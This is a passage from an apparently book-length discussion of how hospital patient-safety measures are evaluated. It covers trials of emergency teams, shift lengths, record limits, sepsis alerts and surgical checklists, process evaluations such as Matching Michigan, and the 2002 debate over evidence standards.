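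Staff in the hospitals with the new teams called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 times in the other hospitals. The combined rate of the three outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without them (p = 0.640). That p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly three fewer to two more events per 1,000 admissions, so the teams could have done anything from halving these events to increasing them by a third.

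Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, consider low power the most likely reason for the result. The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction. But events were much rarer than expected and the ICC was much higher, so they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

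Supporters of the teams also argue that the hospitals delivered the measure badly. Teams had visited only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If a team halves the risk for the patients it reaches, but reaches only 30 per cent of those at risk, the overall risk falls by 15 per cent. A trial needs about four times as many hospitals to detect a 15 per cent reduction as a 30 per cent reduction. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, a single-hospital study that found a benefit, makes a similar point. It reported 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients after 12 months of preparation, against MERIT's 8.7 after four months. However, its patients had all had major surgery, while MERIT's figure covers all admissions, so part of the gap reflects sicker patients rather than better delivery.

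The trial could also have missed a benefit if the control hospitals copied the measure, a problem researchers call contamination. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* reports that the investigators did not publicise the study in the control hospitals, and that committees there agreed to leave their cardiac arrest teams unchanged. Doctors there could still have read about the new teams, and some cardiac arrest teams may already have been seeing patients before their hearts stopped. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, which fits either contamination or a general improvement. But the control hospitals called for help only about a third as often as the hospitals with the new teams, so they had not copied the most visible part of the measure.

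How much poor delivery limits a trial's usefulness depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know whether an early visit can save a patient learns little from a trial in which most of the patients never got one. The same trial is more useful to a health minister who is considering four months of training for every hospital, because many of those hospitals would also call the team too rarely, and the trial's result already reflects this.

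Before a trial, researchers can decide how they will measure delivery in both groups and how much would be enough. Otherwise, anyone can respond to a null result by saying that the safety measure would have worked if people had used it properly. Barker and colleagues' null result is more informative than MERIT's because they measured use of 6-PACK on all 24 wards. MERIT's investigators counted calls but, as Chrysochoou and Gunn point out, did not assess how well each hospital had set up its system.

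Other evidence has not settled the matter. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a randomised trial by Priestley and colleagues in which hospital deaths fell after a nurse-led outreach service was introduced. It also describes a national programme in the Netherlands that coincided with fewer cardiac arrests and other serious events. A Cochrane review of MERIT and the Priestley trial found the evidence inconclusive. Chrysochoou and Gunn nevertheless thought it "self-evident" that treating patients earlier is better, and reported that doctors and nurses at their hospital in Pittsburgh widely agreed that the teams saved lives. They may be right, but randomised trials are meant to provide better evidence than local agreement of this kind.

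### Shorter shifts for junior doctors

Abolishing shifts of 24 hours or more seems safe, because tired doctors make mistakes. In a randomised trial, junior doctors made 36 per cent more serious errors when their schedule included such shifts than when shifts were limited to 16 hours.

Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues tried to confirm this in six children's intensive care units in the United States (*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, 2020). In their crossover trial, ROSTERS, each unit worked for eight months with the long shifts and eight months without them, in random order, with four months to settle in before each period. The researchers could therefore compare each unit with itself at the same time of year. Physician observers followed the junior doctors around the clock, and nurses searched patients' records. Two other physicians, who did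 not know which schedule was in use, then decided whether each incident was a serious error, meaning one that harmed a patient or easily could have.

The doctors slept almost four hours more per week without the long shifts, but they made serious errors more often, at a rate of 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 with the long shifts. Adjusted for unit and period, the rate was 1.53 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72).

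The result varied widely between units. Without long shifts, errors rose in three units, to as much as 5.9 times the earlier rate, hardly changed in two, and fell by 76 per cent in one. The confidence interval looks narrow because the trial recorded almost 3,000 serious errors, but it describes the average in these six units. The result in a seventh unit could easily have been different.

Landrigan and colleagues suspect that workload was the cause. In ROSTERS, shorter shifts left fewer doctors on the unit at any time, so each cared for 8.8 patients on average instead of 6.7. Errors rose in the three units where doctors already had the most patients, and fell in the one where they had the fewest. In the earlier trial, by contrast, the hospital had added a fourth doctor to the usual three.

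This explanation is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the relative risk of errors without long shifts dropped from 1.53 to 0.54, which would mean that shorter shifts prevented almost half of the errors. When they divided workload into four bands, the figure was 0.74, and with three bands it was 1.32. Because the direction of the estimate depends on the number of bands, it can't support a firm conclusion. The trial also did not randomise workload, so this analysis has the same weaknesses as any other non-randomised comparison between hospitals that differ.

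More handovers between doctors are another possible cause, but handovers increased in all six units and only three became less safe. Whatever the cause, ROSTERS tested the measure as many hospitals would introduce it. When the body that accredits US training programmes restricted first-year doctors to 16-hour shifts in 2011, it did not set firm workload limits or provide money for extra staff. It reversed the policy in 2017.

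Two large trials, in surgery and in general medicine, found no change in deaths when hospitals limited the length of doctors' shifts. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (2025) reviews six randomised trials that measured outcomes for the doctors themselves, such as sleepiness, attention and burnout. Some found that shorter shifts helped, and others found no difference.

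### One patient record at a time

A doctor with several patients' electronic records open may order a drug in the wrong one, particularly after an interruption. Official US guidance recommended that hospitals limit doctors to one open record at a time. Expert opinion and interviews supported the idea.

In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether clinicians at a large health system in New York placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when they could open only one patient record at a time. Because the limit could be set separately for each user, the researchers randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians, half to a limit of one open record and half to a limit of four. They counted orders that a clinician placed for one patient, cancelled, and then placed for another. Such an order is usually a mistake the clinician noticed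 in time, so the trial measured near misses rather than injuries.

Clinicians limited to one record had 90.7 such errors per 100,000 ordering sessions, and those allowed four had 88.0. The odds ratio was 1.03 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20).

The groups differed less in practice than their limits suggest. Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66 per cent of their ordering sessions, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The one-record limit could therefore have affected only about a third of sessions. If errors were equally common in both kinds of session and the limit had halved them in that third, the total would have fallen by 17 per cent. That is outside the confidence interval, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

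AHRQ's *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable* notes that the result did not support the advice of either the federal office for health technology or the Joint Commission. The recommendation is no longer in the federal guides on safe use of electronic records. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that several other studies had similar results to the trial, and that the limit seemed to create new hazards, such as clinicians using a colleague's login to get around it. The limit had been a reasonable precaution when nobody had better evidence, but it may have caused harm.

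### Stepped-wedge trials and electronic sepsis screening

Hospitals may refuse to join a trial if half of them have to go without a measure they believe in. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually gets the measure, in an order set by chance. Researchers have used this design for surgical checklists, among other things. A small version for the coloured bands might look like this:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
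|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old labels | Bands | Bands | Bands |
| Group B | Old labels | Old labels | Bands | Bands |
| Group C | Old labels | Old labels | Old labels | Bands |

The evaluator can compare each group before and after the change, and with the groups still waiting for it. Matching Michigan also started groups at different times, but the organisers chose the order instead of randomising it.

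The weakness of the design is that most of the data on the old labels come from early in the year, and most of the data on the bands come from late in the year. Suppose the bands do nothing, but injuries fall everywhere from ten per 10,000 admissions in the first quarter to nine, eight and seven in the next three. The average is then 9.3 with the old labels and 7.7 with the bands, so an evaluator who simply compared the two would wrongly conclude that the bands prevented about 1.7 injuries per 10,000 admissions. The evaluator has to compare groups within the same quarter, or use a statistical model that accounts for changes over time.

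This adjustment was crucial in SCREEN, a trial of electronic screening for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, software monitored the records of patients on 45 wards for two months without showing alerts to anyone. Every two months after that, five more wards, chosen at random, began to see the alerts. The software sent an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. A nurse and a doctor then had to acknowledge it.

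*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a trial that ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, the risk of death among the 60,055 patients analysed was 15 per cent lower with screening, after adjustment (relative risk 0.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

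Before adjustment, death rates were almost the same, at 3.2 per cent with screening and 3.1 per cent without it. There was good reason to adjust. The pandemic arrived a few months into the trial, and 11.8 per cent of patients in the screening group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 per cent in the other group. More patients in the screening group also had weakened immune systems. If the screened patients were sicker, similar death rates could mean that screening saved some of them. But the estimated benefit then depends entirely on how well the model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. A doctor writing for Sensible Medicine criticised the journal article for not discussing whether the effect was large enough to matter to patients, and for leaving the unadjusted difference out of its conclusion.

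The size of the effect is also a little surprising. The adjusted result implies that screening prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, or about 140 in total. Of the 4,299 patients who triggered an alert while screening was on, 80.8 per cent started new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2 per cent of those who triggered a silent alert, a difference of about 370 patients. If the benefit came only from these additional patients, antibiotics would have had to save the lives of more than a third of them. This does not refute the result, because the antibiotic figures are unadjusted and earlier treatment could have saved others who would have received antibiotics anyway. But it is a reason to expect a smaller benefit elsewhere.

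Some outcomes were worse with screening. The adjusted odds of an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest were 24 per cent higher (interval 2 to 50), the odds of starting dialysis were 20 per cent higher (11 to 31), and the odds of a *Clostridium difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, were 30 per cent higher (3 to 65). Screened patients were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure or to acquire bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. A hospital that introduces the alerts should track the possible harms as well as deaths.

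SCREEN still offers better evidence than a before-and-after study could have. In such a study, the pandemic would have started at roughly the same time as the alerts, and researchers could not have separated the effects of the two. The staggered start let researchers compare wards with and without alerts in the same months of the pandemic.

### Rapid trials as routine work

A common objection to randomised trials is that organisations cannot wait for the results. ROSTERS, for example, collected data for almost four years. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has tried to shorten the wait by making small randomised tests part of its everyday work. Leora Horwitz and colleagues described the programme in 2019. In one year, it tested ten practices that the group's hospitals and clinics were already using. *Learning health systems in primary care* lists tests of prompts for flu vaccines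 and smoking advice, reminder letters for appointments, telephone scripts for booking annual visits, and messages asking patients to fill in surveys.

One test was of a new layout and wording for an alert that reminded hospital staff to vaccinate patients against flu. The record system randomly assigned eligible patients to the existing alert or the new version. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* (2025) reports that the new version made hardly any difference to how often the alert appeared. The team then removed the button that let staff dismiss it, and switched the alert off in areas where patients were having procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, with no drop in vaccine orders. In another test, clinics received different messages about helping smokers to quit, stressing payment, quality of care or regulation.

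These tests are fast because the outcome is common and the system already records it. To detect a rise in vaccine orders from 50 to 55 per cent, researchers need about 1,600 patients per arm, and a large hospital group may admit that many in a few weeks. The tests also avoid a long approval process. According to *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, the team worked with the hospital's ethics board beforehand so that it could usually certify the tests as quality improvement, without a separate review of each. Skipping separate review is easy to defend when a test compares two wordings of a reminder, but would be harder to defend for a test of night staffing.

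The two examples measured orders, alerts and advice to smokers, which are process measures. This matters little for flu vaccines, because other research has already linked vaccination with less illness, but the committee has no such research for its coloured bands. NYU Langone has shown that a randomised comparison need not be slow or expensive when the outcome is frequent. Hospitals could test many safety measures this way, including reminders, forms and training sessions, at least for their effect on process measures.

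### Rare harm, changing measures and willing hospitals

Serious injuries from the wrong vial are too rare for this approach. At the old rate of one error in 1,200 injections, a trial would need about 56,000 injections per arm to detect a halving. The ward gives 600 a year, so the committee would need 94 similar wards per arm for a year if outcomes within a ward were uncorrelated, and about 150 if the intracluster correlation were 0.001. For a disaster that strikes one patient in 100,000, a trial would need 4.7 million patients per arm, before allowing for clustering. A trial can instead track near misses or process, or pool data from a whole country, but it cannot directly show that a safety measure prevents events this rare.

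Trials also work best when the measure stays the same throughout. A team that uses plan-do-study-act cycles tries to change its measure every few weeks, so by the time a trial of the first version ends, nobody may be using it. NYU Langone could alter its alert and test again because each round was short. A trial lasting years must either keep the measure fixed or define it loosely enough to allow changes. Landrigan and colleagues let each unit decide how to staff the new schedule, which was realistic but made it harder to tell why the results differed so much.

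Trials with short follow-up can underestimate or overestimate a measure's benefit. MERIT counted events for only six months after the hospitals introduced their teams, and staff may need longer to get used to calling for help. Other benefits wear off when the researchers leave and the training stops. In the US heart surgery programme, for example, infections rebounded in the third year.

Finally, hospitals in a trial are assigned the measure at random, but they are usually not a random sample of all hospitals. Barker and colleagues recruited hospitals by convenience, and those hospitals nominated wards where falls were common. ROSTERS could include only units that still used long shifts. SCREEN took place in hospitals whose electronic records could send an alert within moments. If the 60 hospitals in the label trial joined because they were worried about drug errors, their nurses may already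 read labels carefully, and the bands could prevent fewer injuries there than in hospitals that did not join.

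## Observing how a measure is used, and why results differ between hospitals

Suppose the label trial ends with slightly fewer injuries, on average, in the 30 hospitals that were assigned the coloured bands. Injuries halved in some of these hospitals and did not fall at all in others. Chance would produce some of this variation, but the hospitals may also have used the bands in different ways, and the injury figures can't show how. To find out, someone has to visit the wards. A process evaluation is a study of how staff used a measure and why it did or did not work, usually through observation and interviews.

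### What observers record

Observers at the label hospitals could count how many concentrated vials carry the band, note what the pharmacy does when it runs out of bands, and watch whether nurses look at the band before they draw up the drug. They could also interview nurses about what they think the band means. All of this is part of measuring fidelity, which is whether staff carry out a step, how completely they do it, and whether they do it in a way that could have the intended effect.

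Evaluators can measure fidelity from the hospital's paperwork, from staff's own reports or by direct observation. Paperwork takes little effort to check, but a ticked box doesn't prove that staff did the step. Observation takes more work, and people may take extra care while someone is watching them (the Hawthorne effect). Some evaluators combine methods. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) describes a study at University Hospital Basel that interviewed operating-room staff about the checklist and also observed them using it.

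A much larger process evaluation ran alongside Matching Michigan, the English programme to reduce central-line infections. For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), two researchers spent about 910 hours in 19 adult intensive care units. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which draws on the same fieldwork, reports that the researchers recorded how staff looked after catheters, how they reacted when a colleague's practice worried them, and whether anyone challenged it. The 98 people interviewed face to face included 34 consultants and 28 senior nurses but only eight staff nurses, so the interviews reflect the views of senior staff better than those of bedside staff.

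People who know the ward also give their opinions in a review meeting, but the discussion usually starts from a case that went wrong and involves whoever attends. The English researchers chose units in advance to cover different sizes, regions and types of patient, and included two that had not joined the programme. They followed a stated method, grouping their notes by theme and searching for cases that contradicted their emerging explanation. They were not fully independent, because one of the four authors was the programme's senior clinical lead, but he did not carry out the observations.

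### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour. Others require a conversation, as when team members introduce themselves by name and role or the surgeon describes any critical steps ahead.

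In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients treated before each hospital introduced the checklist with patients treated afterwards, and followed each patient until discharge or for 30 days. Complications fell by 36 per cent and deaths by almost half. The WHO then urged hospitals everywhere to adopt the checklist, and according to Martin and colleagues, safety bodies in many countries enforced the request.

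*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied a whole health system, comparing results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted a checklist. It found no significant fall in deaths or complications. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals, in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order and complications fell sharply.

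| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations without and with the checklist | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 2,263 |
| Length of data collection | Under three months per phase at five hospitals, up to six at three | Three months per phase | Ten months in total |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 11.5% |
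| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

The results for deaths conflict less than they seem to. In Ontario, the odds of death were 9 per cent lower with the checklist, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. The overall fall in Norway and the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent in the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied were not statistically significant either. Haynes and colleagues' headline result for deaths is based on fewer than 60 deaths before the checklist and about 30 after it.

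The results for complications do conflict. The Ontario confidence interval rules out a reduction in the odds of much more than 10 per cent, but complications fell by 36 per cent in the eight hospitals and by 42 per cent in Norway.

### Why the checklist studies disagree

Hospitals that start with poor practice can improve more. In one of the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. In the other seven, complications fell from about 10 per cent to 7. But complications also fell by 31 per cent in the high-income hospitals, and Norway is as wealthy as Ontario, so different starting points can explain only part of the difference in results.

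The studies probably also counted different things. The complication rate before the checklist was five times as high in the Norwegian trial as in Ontario. The trial included heart and brain surgery, which are riskier than most operations, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Three months may be too short for a surgical team to get used to a new routine. But the eight-hospital study found its large effect just as quickly, and it started counting in the first week of use, which weakens this defence of the checklist. Those hospitals did have more help. Each had a local investigator to lead the work, a visit from the main research team and feedback on its own weaknesses.

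The favourable studies may also be biased. The study in eight hospitals had no control group. The people who introduced the checklist also ran the study, and those who counted complications knew whether the checklist was in use. Haynes and colleagues argue that a long-term trend would not produce such a large change in under a year, and that the result was the same whether or not a data collector was in the room. They add that their data collectors would have got better at finding complications over time, which would make the checklist look worse.

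The researchers' results for individual hospitals are harder to explain. They tracked six of the safety steps, such as counting sponges and confirming the patient's identity. One hospital completed all six for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Another raised its completion rate from 4 to 55 per cent, but its complication rate fell only from 7.8 to 6.3 per cent. The introductions and briefings may have made the difference, but the researchers could not measure how often those took place. Or something other than the checklist may have lowered the complication rates. The Norwegian trial is less open to this doubt because its five specialties adopted the checklist in random order, although five is few enough for chance differences between them to matter.

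The remaining explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes on the checklist without having the discussions it calls for. Urbach and colleagues knew when each hospital had adopted a checklist, but not how its teams used it. Urbach later helped to investigate this in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), in which 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in Ontario described how teams used the checklist. They said that teams went through it inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not.

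Studies elsewhere found similar gaps. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using a checklist was standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found that compliance fell short and differed between surgical specialties. Trained staff watched operations at ten of the hospitals and submitted 854 observations. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* (Melekie and Getahun, 2015) found that teams at a hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, used the checklist in 112 of 282 operations. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) suggests that infrequent and poor use probably limits how much harm the checklist prevents. The 12 hospitals in that study reported whether staff had applied each section, so the data could not show whether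 staff were listening.

Of the competing explanations, these studies most clearly support box-ticking. They show that a hospital can adopt a checklist without its teams using it properly, but not that this happened often enough to explain the Ontario result. If the checklist cuts complications by 31 per cent when used properly, as in the high-income hospitals, and has no effect otherwise, Ontario teams would have had to use it properly in fewer than a third of operations to keep the overall reduction within the limit of about 10 per cent. That is possible, but the interviews did not measure how often teams used it properly. Researchers could compare complications between teams that hold the conversation and teams that skip it, but careful teams probably differ in other ways too.

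### Why the Michigan programme may have worked

Popular accounts of the Michigan programme credit its fall in central-line infections to a simple checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, reject this and give six reasons for its success:

- Units felt pressure to join and to do what the other units were doing.
- Regular contact turned them into a community whose members expected good practice from one another.
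- The organisers presented infections as a social problem that staff could solve together, through a movement of their own profession.
- Several different tools, of which the checklist was only one, helped to build commitment on the units.
- Data on infection rates put pressure on units to improve.
- The organisers mostly used persuasion, but were prepared to be firm with units that lagged behind.

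A hospital that copies only the checklist may therefore miss what made the programme work. Dixon-Woods and colleagues compare this with the "cargo cults" that the physicist Richard Feynman described, in which islanders built imitation runways and waited for aeroplanes to land.

Nobody observed the Michigan units for this purpose while the programme was running, because there wasn't enough money. The six reasons are best read as hypotheses, drawn from the original protocol, the recollections of the programme's leaders and general social science theory. Two of the five authors, including Pronovost, had helped to run the programme. The authors acknowledge that their account cannot replace fieldwork done at the time, and they did not try to explain why some units did better than others.

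The account is also based on the assumption that the programme had an effect. The evidence for this comes from studies with control groups, and *Explaining Matching Michigan* describes two of them. One compared 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 in the surrounding region and found a greater fall in Michigan in deaths in hospital, but not in deaths within 30 days. The other was a cluster randomised trial outside Michigan, in which infections fell faster in hospitals that used the programme than in those that did not.

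### The same programme in English units

The English fieldwork let researchers check the six reasons against observation. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one had transformed its practice in response to Matching Michigan, five had used the programme to boost work already under way, and the programme had changed little in the other 11. It copied most of the Michigan programme's components but recreated little of the community among its units. The Michigan units started together, with six weeks of weekly conference calls, and met every six months for up to two days. The English units started at different times and did not meet again after their two training days, and the organisers dropped conference calls because so few people took part.

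The official guidance on central lines was two years old when the Matching Michigan programme began, and many staff thought they had already solved the problem. On one unit, someone had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". Some staff also resented a government agency telling them what to do.

Staff in all 19 units knew the recommended steps, and hand washing and skin cleaning were mostly very good, even in the two units outside the programme. Staff were supposed to use the checklist while a doctor inserted the line, but only eight of the 17 units in the programme understood this, and only two consistently did it. The others filled it in afterwards, if they used it at all. Seniority also affected practice. One junior doctor described inserting lines with no protection except gloves because the consultant did it that way.

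In the transformed unit, staff were shocked to discover how high their infection rate was. A young consultant then arranged for senior nurses to watch insertions and interrupt anyone who broke the rules, including the consultants. Elsewhere, some units dismissed a high rate as bad data, and others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to change.

These observations bear on whether Matching Michigan added little to a wider trend or whether the waiting units copied it. Most staff in the low-impact units credited earlier policies and years of gradual improvement, which supports the first explanation. But the researchers did not visit any units from the last group to join, which had the longest time to copy the others. They also sorted units by how far staff credited the programme, not by a measured change in practice, so a unit with excellent practice would count as low impact if its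 staff credited something else. Nor could they verify the infection rates that units gave them.

Other programmes have had similar problems. *Ten challenges in improving quality in healthcare*, by Dixon-Woods, McNicol and Martin, reviewed the evaluations of five programmes run by the Health Foundation, the charity behind the Safer Patients Initiative. The challenges include convincing staff that a problem exists and that the proposed solution is right, collecting usable data, and keeping a change going when it depends on a few individuals. The review also warns that solving one problem can create another elsewhere. The list is useful to check before starting a programme, but the review did not grade the strength of the evidence, and successful programmes may have faced many of the same challenges.

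### How the units counted infections

The fieldwork also showed that the units arrived at their infection rates in different ways, although all had received the same written definitions. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) found that units differed in which patients they included, how often they sent blood samples, what their laboratories could test, and who compiled the results.

*What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) explains that the programme used two definitions of infection. For a "catheter-associated" infection, one positive sample was enough if a clinician judged that the line was the source. For a "catheter-related" infection, the same organism had to grow in two samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body. Many laboratories were not equipped for the stricter test, so most reported infections depended on clinical judgement. In England, the unit's own doctors usually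 made that judgement, whereas Michigan had used infection-control specialists.

Some units left out low-risk patients, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual cases, such as patients with several lines after complex surgery. These choices can change a unit's reported rate even when its patients and their infections are the same. For example, a unit with three infections in 1,000 catheter-days would have a rate of 3.0 per 1,000. If it excluded 150 days from low-risk patients who had no infections, its rate would rise to 3.5. If it instead excluded 100 days from complex cases that included one of the three infections, its rate would fall to 2.2.

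The researchers found little or no deliberate manipulation, and called the variation "largely artless rather than artful". Staff were making honest decisions about ambiguous cases with different information. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) therefore advises policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards or penalties to such figures. A unit can still track its own rate over time if it counts consistently, but a ranking of units would partly reflect differences in how they count. The programme's central database could not have revealed these differences, because it received only the final figures.

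### Explaining an effect and establishing one

A process evaluation can help explain a measure's effect, but it can't establish that there was one. Staff in the transformed English unit were confident that the programme had reduced their infections, and the account of how it did so is convincing. But the unit started with an unusually high rate, so regression to the mean could have produced part of the fall, and infections were also declining across the country. More interviews on the unit could not separate the programme's effect from these other causes.

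The same caution applies when a trial finds no effect. Martin and colleagues describe a cluster randomised trial of PRASE, a programme that gave wards feedback from patients about safety. The programme made no significant difference to the main outcome, but the process evaluation found that some wards had made good use of the feedback. Perhaps the trial measured the wrong thing, since each ward could choose its own improvements and the outcome measure was crude. But evaluators can nearly always find a few enthusiastic wards, and their enthusiasm doesn't show that the programme reduced harm.

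Explaining differences between hospitals is harder still. Martin and colleagues warn that observations and interviews rarely explain exactly why one site succeeded and another failed, and that trying to use them this way tends to oversimplify. Only one of the 17 English units was transformed, so anything unique to it could explain the result equally well, including its determined consultant, its high starting rate or its history of failed attempts.

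An explanation becomes more useful when someone tests it on new cases. In a group of controlled studies of operating theatres, teams improved more when they combined teamwork training with changes to their working systems. Interviews afterwards suggested that intensive expert support had been important at the more successful sites. Researchers could now test this by randomly assigning that support in a new set of theatres. Before seeing any injury figures, the observers in the label trial could similarly write down which of the 30 hospitals they expect to have gained most from the bands.

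## What evidence should come before a claim of effectiveness

Suppose a hospital outside the label trial wants to introduce the coloured bands this month. The bands cost little, and the trial results are not due for another year. The chief pharmacist thinks it would be wrong to wait while patients are at risk. The finance director replies that the hospital has introduced six sensible ideas in two years and does not know whether any helped. Researchers have had much the same argument since 2002.

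### The exchange of July 2002

*Making Health Care Safer* (Shojania, Duncan and McDonald, 2001) assessed the evidence for nearly 80 safety practices for AHRQ and identified the 11 with the strongest support. Most of the 11 aimed to prevent particular complications, such as blood clots after surgery. Computer systems, teamwork training and other ideas from aviation or nuclear power ranked much lower. According to *An Introduction to the Compendium*, the reviewers defined safety broadly enough to include practices that bordered on general quality of care, such as better pain management, which brought in many well-studied treatments.

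On 24 July 2002, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published an objection to the ranking and a reply from the reviewers. Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety?*, called the review superb and agreed that scientific evidence should guide medical decisions as far as possible. But they thought it would be a mistake to hold back the lower-ranked practices until trials had proved them. Their argument has four steps:

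1. Mistakes in US healthcare cause more than a million injuries and nearly 100,000 deaths a year, so delay costs lives.
2. Many safety practices are hard to test in trials, because the harm is rare or the practice changes a whole system of work.
3. Such practices can have good support of other kinds, from research on human error and from industries that became safer without trials.
4. Hospitals should therefore act on reasonable judgement. They will sometimes be wrong, but the lives they save will far outweigh the mistakes.

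The ranking mattered because it could become rules. Leape and his co-authors explain that AHRQ commissioned the review, giving it a six-month deadline, to inform the National Quality Forum, a standard-setting body whose experts were to agree on a list of best practices. The forum later recommended 30 practices to every US hospital. A speaker in a National Academies lecture said the Joint Commission was "reading off that page" when it raised its requirements for hospitals each year.

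In their reply, *Safe but Sound*, Shojania, Duncan and colleagues (2002) defended the ranking by explaining that clinical practices came out ahead because researchers had studied them more often and more rigorously, not because the reviewers thought teamwork unimportant. They also weighed the appeal of common sense against opportunity cost, which is what a hospital gives up when it spends money and staff time on one practice instead of another.

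The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. In *Trends in adverse events over time*, Shojania and Thomas later described the main choice as one of priorities. Hospitals could start with proven measures against specific complications, or with broader changes that might prevent many kinds of harm but had less supporting evidence. They saw merit in both and noted that the Michigan programme against central-line infections had combined the two.

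### What waiting costs

Shojania returned to the argument in a 2007 *New England Journal of Medicine* article with Auerbach and Landefeld. UCSF's *Evidence of results is key to improving healthcare* (2007) summarises the article. He also answered the argument point by point for a workshop, in the National Academies' *Submitted Responses*. On urgency, he replies that cancer, heart disease and AIDS kill at least as many people as poor-quality care, and doctors still expect trials of new treatments for them. If a safety measure fails, the patients it was meant to protect also lose time, because the hospital has stopped looking for something better.

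But waiting for more evidence can also lead to deaths. By 1973, controlled studies had shown that clot-dissolving drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack by about a fifth. Experts did not recommend the drugs for routine use until about 14 years later, and in the meantime researchers ran another 25 randomised trials. If 12 per cent of patients would otherwise have died, the drugs would have saved 24 lives per 1,000 patients treated. This is a strong argument against asking for more evidence than a decision needs, but a weaker one for acting without trials, because trials showed that the drugs worked.

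Safety practices are hard to test partly because there is little money for testing them. Shojania and Thomas noted in 2013 that the US National Institutes of Health had a budget of about $30 billion, roughly 60 times that of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Critics who demand trials of safety measures should therefore also say who will pay for them. Some harms are too rare to study in any affordable trial, but many, such as falls and infections, are common enough.

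### What other industries can prove

People often cite anaesthesia as a field where safety improved without trials. *The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* describes improvements of an order of magnitude within a few decades, and credits much of this to ideas from safety science as well as to new technology. One such technology was the pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that measures oxygen in the blood, and few anaesthetists would now work without it.

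Moller and colleagues (1993) tested the oximeter in a Danish trial with 20,802 patients. Staff with oximeters noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications overall. The trial was much too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. If oximeters prevented one death in every 10,000 operations, the group that had them would have had about one death fewer, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Leape and colleagues are therefore right that a missing trial result does not make a measure useless. But the record of anaesthesia as a whole doesn't show which of its many changes saved lives, which a hospital needs to know if it wants to copy only a few of them.

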